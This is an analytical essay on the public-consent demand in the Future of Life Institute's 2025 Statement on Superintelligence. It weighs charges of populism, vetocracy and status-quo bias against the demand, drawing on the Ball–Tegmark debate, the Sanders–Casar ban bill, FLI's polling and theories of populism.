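# Is a public consent requirement for superintelligence populist, a recipe for vetoes, or biased toward the status quo?

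## The demand for public consent and the charges against it

The Statement on Superintelligence is an open letter calling for a ban on building AI far more capable than any human until the public supports the work and scientists agree that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, organized the letter and launched it on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The first signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) gave an early count of 32,214 names in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A few months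 later, the political theorist Tony Rost put the figure above 133,000 in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026).

Regulators often require a company to satisfy experts before it sells something dangerous. They much less often require it to win over the public as well. The letter demands both, and its demand for public consent is open to several kinds of objection.

### The wording

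The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI distinguishes such systems from what it calls AI tools, which it expects to bring health and prosperity and does not want to ban.

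That is a high bar, and a program that beats every chess player or finds drug candidates faster than any chemist falls well short of it. But the definition is easily widened. FLI's own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), relaxes "essentially all" tasks to "most". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set the bar lower still when they proposed an American ban in September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which a determined prosecutor might apply to models already on sale. The British campaign group ControlAI instead defines superintelligence by the danger it poses. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers any system that could seriously damage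 national security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Under a wider definition, more ordinary research would have to wait for permission.

Both of FLI's conditions must hold before the ban can be lifted. If scientists have not agreed that superintelligence would be safe, the ban stays regardless of public support. The public condition therefore changes the outcome only when scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public still says no. The phrase "not lifted before" makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient, so the ban could continue even after both are met. The thresholds are not defined either, including how many scientists make a consensus, how strong public support must be, and whether "public" means one country's voters or everyone.

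Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and signatory, said in the press release that the proposal demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban "in the usual sense". His description fits the scientific condition well but leaves out the public one, since a majority can dislike a technology that is safe.

### Forbidden until approved

A default rule applies when nobody has made a decision. For most technologies, the default favours the builder, who may develop and sell a product until a legislature or regulator restricts it. New medicines are the familiar exception. In the United States, AI falls under the usual rule, and the White House has taken steps to keep it there. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a company releases a new model, though it includes some national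 security measures.

The signatories want to reverse this with a consent requirement, a rule that forbids an activity until the public has approved it by some procedure. Developers of superintelligence would then have to assemble a majority for permission, whereas today its opponents have to assemble one for a ban.

The difference is clearest in a deadlock. Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version a day later. According to The Standard, both were still in committee after the November elections. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel presented a bill with the same title as ControlAI's draft, but Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support it and that it was unlikely to become law. The companies may carry on while the bills are pending. If the default were reversed,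 the same delay would have kept their laboratories from doing so.

Not every ban contains a consent requirement, though. As Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes it, the American bill would outlaw superintelligence permanently and require companies to get authorization from a new federal department, advised by experts, for advanced models that fall short of superintelligence. The public's only say would be in electing the Congress that passed the law. ControlAI's draft would punish development with up to life in prison, would not accept good intentions or expected benefits as a defence, and has no clause for lifting the ban if voters change their minds. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is closer in structure to FLI's Statement. It would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress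 enacts legislation to safeguard the public from the dangers of AI. The Statement also makes prohibition the default, but it does not specify how the prohibition would be lifted.

### Four charges

Much of the case against public consent comes from older arguments about voters and building permits. Applied to superintelligence, these arguments lead to four separate charges.

The populism charge concerns who makes the final decision. Political scientists most often define populism as the view that politics is a moral struggle between a pure people and a corrupt elite, and that politics should express the people's general will. In everyday speech, the word often means letting the crowd overrule those who know better. A critic can bring the charge in both senses. Whether a superintelligent system would be safe is among the most technical questions voters could face, and most of them have neither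 the training nor much reason to study it. A public consent requirement would still let them overrule a scientific consensus, on the word of campaigners who claim to speak for the people against a few rich companies.

FLI's leaders have given this charge some support. In Hardin's release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, announces that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's poll found that 5% supported the present course of unregulated development, so his 95% includes everyone who gave any other answer, even the undecided. Still, voters' ignorance is not enough to establish the charge. Rost describes both sides of an older dispute. The philosopher Jason Brennan holds that voters' incompetence justifies restricting who takes part in politics. David Estlund answers with what he calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that superior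 knowledge makes someone the rightful boss. For example, a physicist may know far better than her neighbours how likely an explosion is, but that knowledge doesn't give her the right to run the risk on their street.

A different worry is vetocracy, or "rule by veto", Francis Fukuyama's word for a system in which so many actors can block action that little gets done. A veto point is any person, body or stage whose refusal is enough to stop a project. Rinehart (2024) gives an example from San Francisco in *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*. A restaurant called Gyro Xpress used the city's review process to force a public hearing and blocked a falafel shop from opening next door. Rinehart distinguishes this from red tape, which regulates how people behave through rules that can each be judged on their merits. A vetocracy gives a rival, a neighbour or a slow agency the means to stop something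 useful.

Applied to the Statement, the charge is that "the public" is not a single person, so any serious attempt to obtain its buy-in will give vetoes to states, courts, host towns and foreign governments, and the most reluctant of them will block the project. If five bodies would each approve 80% of projects and they decide independently, about a third of projects will pass all five. Real bodies watch one another, so the true figure is probably higher. Rinehart complains, in nearly FLI's words, of the belief that a project must have the neighbourhood's buy-in before it can proceed. But he grants that projects affecting many people's quality of life deserve public input, and it is hard to think of one that would affect more people than superintelligence.

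Status quo bias means giving the present state extra weight just because it is the present state. Critics argue that people fear new machines and grow used to old ones, so a new technology will nearly always fail a test of public support held before anyone has used it. They add that the people who stand to lose know who they are, while many who would gain don't yet know it. One reader of thezvi asked whether any technology had ever met the two criteria, and listed fire, the printing press, cars and cellphones among the doubtful cases.

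Delaying superintelligence can also harm people. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation competitiveness* (2026), a statement from a Washington technology think tank, lists medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower household costs among the benefits a ban would put at risk. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that when Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban after the November 2026 elections, one user replied that he had terminal lung cancer and that AI-powered research might save him. His message is hard to answer. But ITIF was attacking the American bill, which would also pause advanced models well short of superintelligence. FLI's proposal would leave medical AI tools alone, so the fair objection to it is the loss of whatever superintelligence would add to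 those tools, and nobody knows how much that is.

A person can also refuse superintelligence without being biased toward the status quo. Someone who turns down a machine because it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and who would also switch it off if it had been running for years, objects to its danger rather than its novelty. The poll gives some reason to think that many Americans reason this way. *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, an article in Transformer, whose publisher takes money from FLI, reports that 30% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed and another 34% would accept it once somebody had shown it to be safe and controllable. On those figures, a unanimity rule could never be met, but an ordinary majority looks winnable. However, people's answers to a pollster about a hypothetical proof of safety are weak evidence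 of how they would vote on a real one.

The remaining charge is that the demand is rhetoric. The Statement requires "strong public buy-in" but doesn't specify an electorate, a threshold, a date or who would do the counting, so no one could establish whether the demand had been met. Each signatory can imagine the procedure they prefer, which may be why Bannon and Rice both signed. The Statement also doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, or on whom. The policy writer Dean Ball made a version of this criticism of the whole Statement, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed it, conceded that it was not a detailed policy proposal.

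### How the charges collide

The four charges cannot all be true of the same arrangement. If public buy-in is only a slogan with no procedure behind it, it has not yet given uninformed voters any power, created a veto point or delayed any developer. A critic might reply that the phrase is empty now but will become dangerous once somebody specifies a procedure. That position is coherent, but it is an objection to whatever procedure is specified, and some procedures are much worse than others.

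A single national majority vote is about as open to the charge of populism as a procedure can be, but it is not a vetocracy. Apart from the scientists, only the electorate has a veto, and once it approves, no neighbour or rival can block the decision. If every state must consent, a handful of holdouts can defeat a large majority. That rule may have other faults, but it is close to the reverse of the unchecked majority rule that the populism charge describes. Rinehart quotes a Bay Area resident's complaint about similar obstruction, that about six people oppose nearly every new development in San Francisco and hold back the entire city.

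The remedies also conflict. People who worry about ignorant majorities will want courts, expert panels and supermajorities, but each of these gives a veto to another body or a large enough minority. Those more concerned about vetoes will want to take the decision away from local bodies and settle it with a single vote, which gives the majority more power.

A panel of laureates can be as attached to the present as any electorate, since status quo bias depends less on who decides than on what happens by default and when the question comes up. Veto points don't always block new technology, either. Fukuyama's original complaint was that American institutions make it hard for the government to act, and that includes banning a technology. When a technology is allowed by default, every extra veto point in Congress helps the companies developing it.

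### Four questions for other cases

The many past disputes over public consent, on matters such as buildings, water supplies and physics experiments, are the best evidence on the charges against it. They differ so much that a lesson from one can easily mislead when applied to another. Four questions help to sort them.

Who could block? A town-wide majority and a single litigious neighbour can both stop a project, but only the neighbour is evidence of vetocracy.

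When residents block an apartment building, much of the harm falls on people who would have lived there and who often have no vote in the town. If the warnings about superintelligence are right, the danger falls on everyone. One signatory argues in *the perpetual technological cage* that, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks but only some would share the gains. The claim to a say is strongest when the people deciding are the ones in danger, and by that standard one country's referendum would include only a small part of those affected.

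A later vote can lift a ban on superintelligence, just as a council can grant a permit it once refused. Allowing superintelligence might be irreversible, because a system that escaped control could leave nobody in a position to reconsider. But a ban can also do irreversible harm, since lifting it would not help a patient who had already died waiting for a treatment.

The populism charge is strong only when the public overrules a settled body of scientists, not when it has to choose between two camps of them. Experts still disagree widely about superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio want the prohibition, while researchers at the leading companies are trying to build superintelligence.

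## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: slogan or procedure?

Dean Ball thinks the Statement on Superintelligence could not be turned into workable law. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and he helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He debated this with FLI's president, Max Tegmark, on the podcast Doom Debates, in an episode that also ran as Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Most of his case is about the ban itself and its safety condition, but the difficulties he raises also apply, often more severely, to establishing that the public has agreed.

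### Ball's case against a ban

A law banning superintelligence would have to define it. Ball asks his listeners to imagine a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and made a century of progress in some sciences in five or ten years. It writes code and reasons about the law better than any person, and it speeds up AI research. He expects something like it by about 2030 and doesn't expect it to threaten humanity, but he thinks a ban would cover it under many plausible legal definitions of superintelligence. In practice, he predicts, legislators would ban whichever future model frightened them, so they might allow GPT-6 but outlaw GPT-7.

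Ball doesn't believe scientists can reach a consensus on the safety of superintelligence by theorising. He thinks somebody has to build it, or large parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting. If the law stops everyone from building it, nobody can collect the evidence needed to lift the ban.

The government would therefore have to exempt someone. Ball fears that the exempt group would gain a monopoly on superintelligence, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel", which he considers dangerous in itself. He also doubts that governments would cooperate well enough to enforce the ban.

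The last step is the weakest. Tegmark points out that biologists need special facilities and prior approval to work on dangerous pathogens, and governments approve many laboratories. A government could license several AI laboratories in the same way. Scientists could also keep studying weaker systems, which the Statement leaves legal, although nobody knows how well the lessons would apply to superintelligence.

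In online exchanges that Zvi Mowshowitz collected after the launch, Ball wrote that he would have "remained silent" if the Statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. His worry about research explains this, because a permanent ban would not need to exempt a builder to gather evidence for lifting it. Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised, since he had assumed that the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball was wrong about how he would have reacted, and Mowshowitz may well have been right, because a badly drafted definition would outlaw the same useful systems under a permanent ban as under a temporary one.

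Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI at the time, endorsed Ball's objection and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz answered that Krishnan doesn't expect even human-level AI any time soon. If superintelligence is that far off, a ban on it would not affect ordinary AI development for years. Krishnan's description is accurate only if the law ends up setting a much lower threshold for superintelligence than the definition the signatories endorsed.

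### Agreement first, details later

The blogger Scott Alexander defended the Statement's vagueness. According to thezvi, he argued that a general statement of values creates common knowledge that people care about a problem, and that specific plans can follow. A widely held opinion becomes common knowledge only when each person knows that the others hold it, and that they know the same about everyone else. If sixty senators privately worry about superintelligence but each believes he is the only one, none of them will sponsor a bill. A public letter with famous names on it can get them to speak up without changing their opinions, even if it contains no draft law.

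Alexander also asked why even the clumsy regime that Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Mowshowitz pressed the same point. He understood Ball and Krishnan to be offering a choice between building superintelligence about as soon as it becomes possible and giving a world body unchecked power, and he thought people should be able to reject the first without endorsing the second.

Earlier open letters give this defence some support. In March 2023 FLI published a far more specific demand, a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Mowshowitz, who declined to sign the letter, reports that critics have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about AI. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed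 no policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Two letters are a small sample, but they suggest why an organiser would leave the procedure for later.

Tegmark himself defended the statement by analogy with child labour. He argued that reformers were right to demand a ban on it before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence is.

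Another problem with the analogy is that the reformers weren't proposing to bring child labour back once the public supported it. The Statement is vague about how its ban would end, as well as about what it would ban. A legislature can define superintelligence before the ban starts, just as reformers could leave it to decide how old a child was. But before the ban could end, somebody would have to judge whether public support was "strong", with companies ready to build and fortunes depending on the answer.

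### Safety standards without a definition

In the debate, Tegmark went further and argued that the law needn't define superintelligence. Regulators would list the harms society won't accept, and a company would have to show that its system was very unlikely to cause them.

He illustrates this with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused babies to be born without arms or legs. A rule banning only drugs with that effect would allow one that destroyed the kidneys. So regulators ask companies to measure all side effects in trials, and independent experts weigh the harms against the benefits. He says nuclear power is regulated in a similar way. Before a company may build a reactor, it has to show by calculation that a meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years, and it can choose any design that meets the target. The maker of a very powerful AI system would have to show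 that people could keep it under control.

This answers much of Ball's first objection. The brilliant AI mathematician in his example would get a licence as long as it stayed under control, no matter how far it outperformed humans.

But Ball doubts that anyone could write the tests. He says that aviation regulators check statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash, and that nobody yet knows the equivalent statements for a general-purpose AI. He expects standards to grow out of experience over a decade or more, possibly after superintelligence has arrived. Tegmark replies that people could learn from accidents with cars, but that hydrogen bombs are too destructive for that approach. Ball concedes that lawsuits can't remedy the largest disasters. If an AI company caused a pandemic that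 did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt it and still recover very little.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution and signed the Statement, dislikes the idea of regulating AI the way drugs are regulated. He grants Ball that turning the Statement into workable policy won't be easy. But if nobody can say what evidence would show that a system is safe, that is at least as good a reason to delay building it as to drop the requirement.

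Tegmark opens the debate by objecting to superintelligence without a consensus that it is controllable "or that people even want it", and he cites FLI's poll. But the public has no role in the licensing scheme he then describes, in which experts with no money at stake decide whether a product is a net benefit to the American people. Drug approval doesn't require a public vote, so his analogy supports the Statement's safety condition but provides no precedent for requiring public buy-in.

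Ball says more about the public, and he is pessimistic. He expects democratic politics to stretch any AI regulator's powers well beyond catastrophic risk. People would demand, for example, that a model not put anyone out of work, and those protecting their own positions would use the rules as a "cudgel" against useful technology. This is a stronger objection to public buy-in than to safety standards. A regulator's mandate can exclude job losses, but voters can say no for any reason, and a vote cast to protect an income counts as much as one cast out of concern for safety.

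The signatories could reply that she is entitled to it. The Statement's preamble, which thezvi reproduces, lists "human economic obsolescence" among the concerns about superintelligence, along with losses of freedom and the risk of extinction. If the machine would make nearly everyone's work worthless, it is hard to see why people should have a say about the explosion but not about their livelihoods.

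### What the phrase leaves blank

"Buy-in" is an odd word for consent, because managers usually seek it for decisions they have already made. Kokotajlo recalls hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks), because otherwise people would be angry and wouldn't let the company build it. If buy-in means that, a public refusal is a reason to try harder to persuade people. The signatories presumably mean that a refusal should count. For it to count, a law would have to settle at least five things the Statement leaves open: whom to ask, what to ask them, how much support is enough, how long the support has to last, and who certifies the result.

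FLI polled Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. The statement's signatories also come from other countries, and include the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese AI laboratory. Consent from an American majority would not give Chinese or Nigerian voters any say over a risk they share.

The choice of question matters just as much. A pollster could ask whether companies should build superintelligence, whether they should be allowed to build it once scientists agree that it is safe, or whether a particular company should switch on a particular system. The same person could sensibly answer yes to the second question and no to the other two.

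FLI's poll can support at least four different headlines, depending on how one groups the answers. 30% of respondents chose "never", 34% would wait for proof of safety, 5% backed the present course, and 31% gave a different answer or none.

| Possible headline | Who it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Americans reject the present course | Everyone except its supporters | 95% |
| Americans want superintelligence stopped, at least until it is safe | "Never" plus "once shown to be safe" | 64% |
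| Americans want it banned forever | "Never" only | 30% |
| Americans would not ban it forever | Everyone except those who chose "never" | 70% |

Tegmark uses the 95% headline. An AI company's press office could use the 70% one just as honestly, since both count the undecided. thezvi says 64% agreed with the Statement, which is fairer, but that figure combines people who never wanted superintelligence with people who wanted it once it was safe. Neither answer mentions public support or a vote.

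The poll can also show how much depends on whether "strong" means a bare majority, two thirds or three quarters, since it could mean any of these. Suppose that scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, and that everyone who made safety their condition then supports developing it. Together with the supporters of the present course, that makes 39% in favour. A developer would then need a little over a third of the remaining 31% to reach a bare majority of the whole public, and nearly nine in ten of them to reach two thirds. It could not reach three quarters even if all of them agreed.

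Public opinion on AI can change within weeks. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that public sentiment towards AI had dipped after the November elections. A developer might win a vote in October that it would have lost in December, and by then the system might be running. If nobody can switch off a superintelligence that has escaped control, the public can't withdraw its consent. This is a reason to ask the public more than once before permission takes effect, but the Statement contains no such rule.

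Somebody also has to decide when the condition has been met. Tegmark wants independent experts without a financial interest to judge safety. The Statement doesn't say who would judge public support, and the four headlines show that neither a campaign group nor a developer could do so.

### The ban in legal language

The drafting of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act showed that Ball's predictions about definitions were at least partly right. The summary that Sanders and Casar published in early September 2026 included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release for the bill's introduction three weeks later, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Ball's system, which excels at mathematics, law and code, would probably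 have been illegal under the earlier wording and might be illegal under the later one. It would be legal under FLI's much narrower definition.

The bill also includes an alternative definition, close to Tegmark's approach, that covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however intelligent it is otherwise. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would further ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. A list of harms also needs careful drafting, since a ban on systems that can deceive humans could cover a program that bluffs at poker.

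A pause on advanced AI would affect companies sooner than the other parts would. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it covers systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would need about twelve days to do that many. The threshold measures the computation used to train a system rather than what the system can do, so a harmless model could exceed it and a dangerous one could stay below.

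The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and obtain final approval before releasing it. According to Tom's Guide, the department could also order a company to disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet.

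Krishnan's label fits this bill better than it fits the Statement. Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, attacked the bill as a ban on "advances in artificial intelligence". Casar said it wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the two lawmakers but wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporting statements from two people inside the industry, a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself.

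Ball's prediction of a monopoly looks weaker. The official descriptions of the bill mention no sanctioned builder of superintelligence, and several companies could hold charters for advanced systems. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, and the department's duties include supervising the destruction of any that somebody builds anyway. But Sanders and Casar avoid the monopoly by dropping the Statement's provision for lifting the ban if its conditions are met. Ball said he could have lived with a ban that said "never", which is more or less what they wrote.

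The one-page summary and the press release drop the public condition. Neither mentions a vote, a poll or any other test of public support.

Sanders came closer to a consent requirement in his data-centre bill of March 2026. According to a summary on the legislation site congress.wiki, the bill would ban construction until there are laws that require "community approval", among other things. But the community is presumably the people living near the data centre, and a town can reject one because of the noise, or welcome it for the tax revenue, without having any view on superintelligence.

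A supporter of the Statement could answer that Congress is the procedure. A permanent ban lasts until a later Congress repeals it, which takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. This reading settles most of what the Statement leaves open. The public is American voters, they answer through the people they elect, and the rules for counting votes are established. The reading is reasonable, but it makes "strong public buy-in" no more demanding than passing an ordinary law. Congress could repeal the ban while most voters wanted to keep it. In a speech that Giella reports, Sanders himself complains about the hundreds of millions of dollars that technology companies put into campaign contributions and lobbying.

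### The position in December 2026

While the bill sat in committee, the companies moved towards the Statement's other condition. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes their proposal that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They also wanted shared standards, so that cautious companies wouldn't lose out to reckless ones. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that his company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself.

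This is close to the licensing scheme that Tegmark defended against Ball. But Altman and Brockman propose to limit how smart superintelligence becomes, so they assume that somebody will build it. The passages that Phillips quotes would require developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient, but not to find out whether anyone wants the product.

Sanders answered in the Senate on 2 December by declaring AI a "national emergency". The declaration had no legal effect because only a president can declare one, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders relied heavily on public opinion. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he cited polls in which 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities and 81% thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI. He also cited local votes to restrict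 data centres in 46 of 47 places, and called those votes an "unmistakable message".

None of these figures answers the question in the Statement. Someone can want stricter rules for chatbots, or oppose a data centre on her road, and still be content for OpenAI to build superintelligence elsewhere. A Politico poll that Giella mentions comes closer. It found that about two in three Americans see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but people who see that risk may still be willing to accept it.

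In the same speech, Sanders asked senators to start listening to the experts rather than take his word for it. As long as Hinton, Bengio and most voters all want more caution, he can appeal to both scientists and the public. He didn't say which should prevail if they disagreed.

He plans to reintroduce the bill in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Gioino notes that he will then have a Senate majority behind him, though some of its members may not support a ban. President Trump could still veto the bill. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

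### Whether a vague demand can be reasonable

Critics are right that the statement's text is rhetorical, but a vague demand can still have clear cases. The American constitution promises a speedy trial without giving a number of days, yet a defendant who has waited twenty years clearly didn't get one. On FLI's figures, 5% of Americans support the present course, which isn't strong public buy-in on any definition. The ban would also stay while scientists disagree about safety, so nobody yet has to know how much buy-in would be enough.

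The demand is a reasonable and clear enough objection to what the companies are doing now, but it is useless as a rule for ending a ban. If scientists announced tomorrow that superintelligence was safe, and 55% of Americans approved of it, both sides would claim to have won, and the Statement could not settle which side was right.

Ball's own record suggests that it is better to say in advance what would change your mind. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, because he wasn't convinced that the next models would be dangerous. But he said at the time that a model capable of deliberate, step-by-step reasoning would change his mind about some of this. OpenAI released such a model, o1, around the time of the bill's veto. Ball revised his estimate of the risk, and a year later he supported SB 53, a narrower bill based on the same idea.

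FLI could do the same for public buy-in by naming an electorate, a question and a margin now, while no company has a finished system waiting for the result. Alexander argued in defence that the specifics could come after the agreement. More than a year later, a bill has brought some specifics to Congress, but the ones its sponsors advertise do not include public consent.

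## Is the demand populist?

A proposal can be popular, or let a majority decide, without being populist, though people often use the word for either. The Brexit referendum shows the difference. Leaving the European Union was popular enough to win, and the vote was majoritarian because the smaller side had to accept the result. The populism came afterwards, when Nigel Farage, a former leader of the UK Independence Party, celebrated a "victory for real people", as the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller (2017) recalls in *The Trump Era*. Farage spoke as if the 48% who had voted to remain were less real.

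A referendum on superintelligence would be majoritarian too. A two-thirds rule would be less so, since a minority could block the majority. Whether either rule would be populist depends on what its supporters believe about the people and about those who disagree with them.

Scholars disagree about which beliefs count as populist. Urbinati (2019) opens *Political Theory of Populism* by calling the difficulty of defining the word proverbial. *Making Sense of Populism* (2020), an essay in *Catalyst*, blames an "academic gold rush" for the number of competing definitions. Some Latin Americanists treat populism as a tactic leaders use to rally a disorganised public, a definition that would cover many election campaigns. Four other accounts give more precise tests.

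### What each account looks for

The most widely used definition of populism comes from the political scientist Cas Mudde. It describes populism as the view that a pure people confronts a corrupt elite and that politics should express the general will. In his lecture *Populism in Europe*, he adds that populists see each group as uniform, and he calls populism a "thin-centred" ideology. It offers little guidance on taxes or schools, so socialists and nationalists can both adopt it.

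His definition requires a speaker to present the conflict as a moral one. One way to check whether a complaint does this is to imagine it being made about saints. If six saints were about to gamble with everyone's lives, most people would still want them to ask first, so a complaint about not being asked doesn't depend on anyone being corrupt. A complaint about greed would make no sense if it were made about saints.

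Müller considers criticising elites part of ordinary citizenship. Populists, he argues, also claim that they alone represent the people, which implies that their rivals are crooks and that citizens who disagree are not part of the real people. In *They, the People*, a critical review of the book, D'Eramo quotes Müller's shortest version of this argument, that populists do not claim to be "the 99 per cent" but imply that they are "the 100 per cent". So a populist who loses an election says that the silent majority hasn't spoken yet, or that somebody stopped it from speaking.

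In *On Populist Reason* (2005), the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau started with people who ask the authorities for separate things, such as housing, water or schools. If the authorities ignore all of them, these people may notice that they have a common opponent and begin to act as one people against it, usually under a slogan vague enough to cover every grievance. By Laclau's test, a movement that joins unmet demands in this way is populist, whatever its tone. It doesn't have to claim that the people are pure or that it alone represents them.

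According to a summary by ECPR, a European association of political scientists, Nadia Urbinati argues in *Me the People* that populist leaders claim to speak to and for the people directly. She says they accuse intermediaries, especially parties and independent media, of betraying ordinary citizens. That may be too general, since *Populism and democracy* finds that populist movements' attitudes to intermediaries vary greatly with context.

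### The scientists' veto

The Statement's wording doesn't set a pure people against a corrupt elite. Its preamble, as thezvi reproduces it, aims to publicise the growing number of "experts and public figures who oppose a rush to superintelligence". Experts and public figures are an elite by most standards. The preamble mentions the AI companies because they have announced that they want to build superintelligence, and it doesn't accuse them of greed or bad faith. The signatories also leave the public free to say yes, whereas a populist of Müller's kind claims to know already what the people want and so has no reason to ask them.

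The strongest objection to the charge is the Statement's other condition, which keeps the ban in place for as long as scientists disagree about safety, whatever the public wants. Populists, as Mudde defines them, want politics to express the general will, but the signatories would let specialists block it indefinitely. *Understanding Populism* links populists' suspicion of expertise to their egalitarianism, because expertise gives some people more influence than others, and the signatories would write that inequality into law.

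A critic could answer that populists have sometimes liked experts. Canada's Social Credit movement wanted the public to choose the broad aims of policy and experts to work out how to achieve them. But those experts were supposed to carry out the public's wishes, whereas scientists under the Statement could refuse to go along with what the public wanted.

A stronger criticism is that the scientists can veto lifting the ban but can't lift it over the public's objection.

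### Common sense against academics

Overruling scientists can be a distinct form of populism. In *Science-related populism*, Mede and Schäfer (2020) describe a set of ideas in which virtuous ordinary people confront an immoral academic elite that has usurped two kinds of authority. "Decision-making sovereignty" is the power to decide what scientists research, when, how and by whom, including whether to curtail work that people find troubling. "Truth-speaking sovereignty" is the power to decide what counts as true. Science-related populists trust common sense and daily experience more than theories and experiments, so they want ordinary people to have both powers.

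As president of Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro claimed the first power for the public when he said that legitimate research must "generate immediate return to the taxpayer". The British politician Michael Gove came closer to claiming the second when he said that people "have had enough of experts".

The Statement gives the public a share of the first power, because voters could stop superintelligence from going ahead, but none of the second, because scientists would decide whether it was safe. A voter might fully accept the scientists' assessment and still not want a machine that made her work worthless. Mede and Schäfer explicitly exclude comparable objections, such as concerns about the ethical and social implications of biotechnology, from their account of populism. In practice, voters may not separate safety from desirability, and the disputes over water fluoridation are better evidence on that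 problem.

Researchers can measure populist attitudes directly. The survey dataset *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* uses a scale of eight statements, one of which is "Ordinary people are of good and honest character". Others express a low opinion of scientists. Someone could reject all eight and still sign the Statement on Superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and they would presumably reject all eight.

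FLI has more reason to worry about a subtler form of populism. Mede and Schäfer discuss Ylä-Anttila's study of two right-wing Finnish websites whose users accepted the scientific method but thought the research establishment was corrupt and turned to their own authorities. A campaigner could treat AI researchers the same way by dismissing everyone on a company's payroll and counting only those who share her fears. Company scientists have a financial stake in the answer, which is a respectable reason to discount their views. And Bengio, whom Hardin introduces as the most cited AI scientist in the world, is not a fringe authority. But the scientific condition would be worth little if only worried scientists counted as independent.

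### The campaign around the text

The critics' best reply is to concede all of this but argue that the campaign may be populist even if the text is not. Most people hear about the Statement through press releases, podcasts and speeches, which use more heated language than the Statement itself.

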